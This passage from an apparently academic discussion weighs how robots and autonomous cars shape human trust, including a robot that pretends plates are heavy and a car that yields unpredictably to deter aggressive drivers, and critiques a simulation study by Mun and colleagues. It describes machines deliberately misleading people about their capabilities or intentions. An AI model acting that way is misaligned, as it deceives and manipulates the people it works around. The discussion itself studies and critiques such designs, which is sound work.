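Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a robot may change someone's trust. That would slow manipulation, but it could also delay a justified warning. If the arm's gripper breaks, for example, the worker's trust should fall immediately. Limiting how far trust may depart from the robot's measured reliability would avoid this problem, but it would require good estimates of both trust and reliability.

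An unpredictable car is harder to judge than a robot that pretends plates are heavy. If the car gives way half the time, a driver who puts the chance at 50% is right. The driver could know how the controller works and still be unable to exploit it. The plate-carrying robot's trick, however, would fail as soon as the person understood it. The objection to the car is therefore more about the discomfort it causes than about deception.

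A car that openly and consistently claimed its right of way might avoid both problems. Mun and colleagues simulated a predictable, assertive car and found that it held drivers back no better than the yielding one. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever they stayed fairly certain how the car would behave, even if they were certain it would push in. Real drivers might well slow down if they knew the car wouldn't. The user study did not include a predictable, assertive car, so it cannot show whether unpredictability is necessary.
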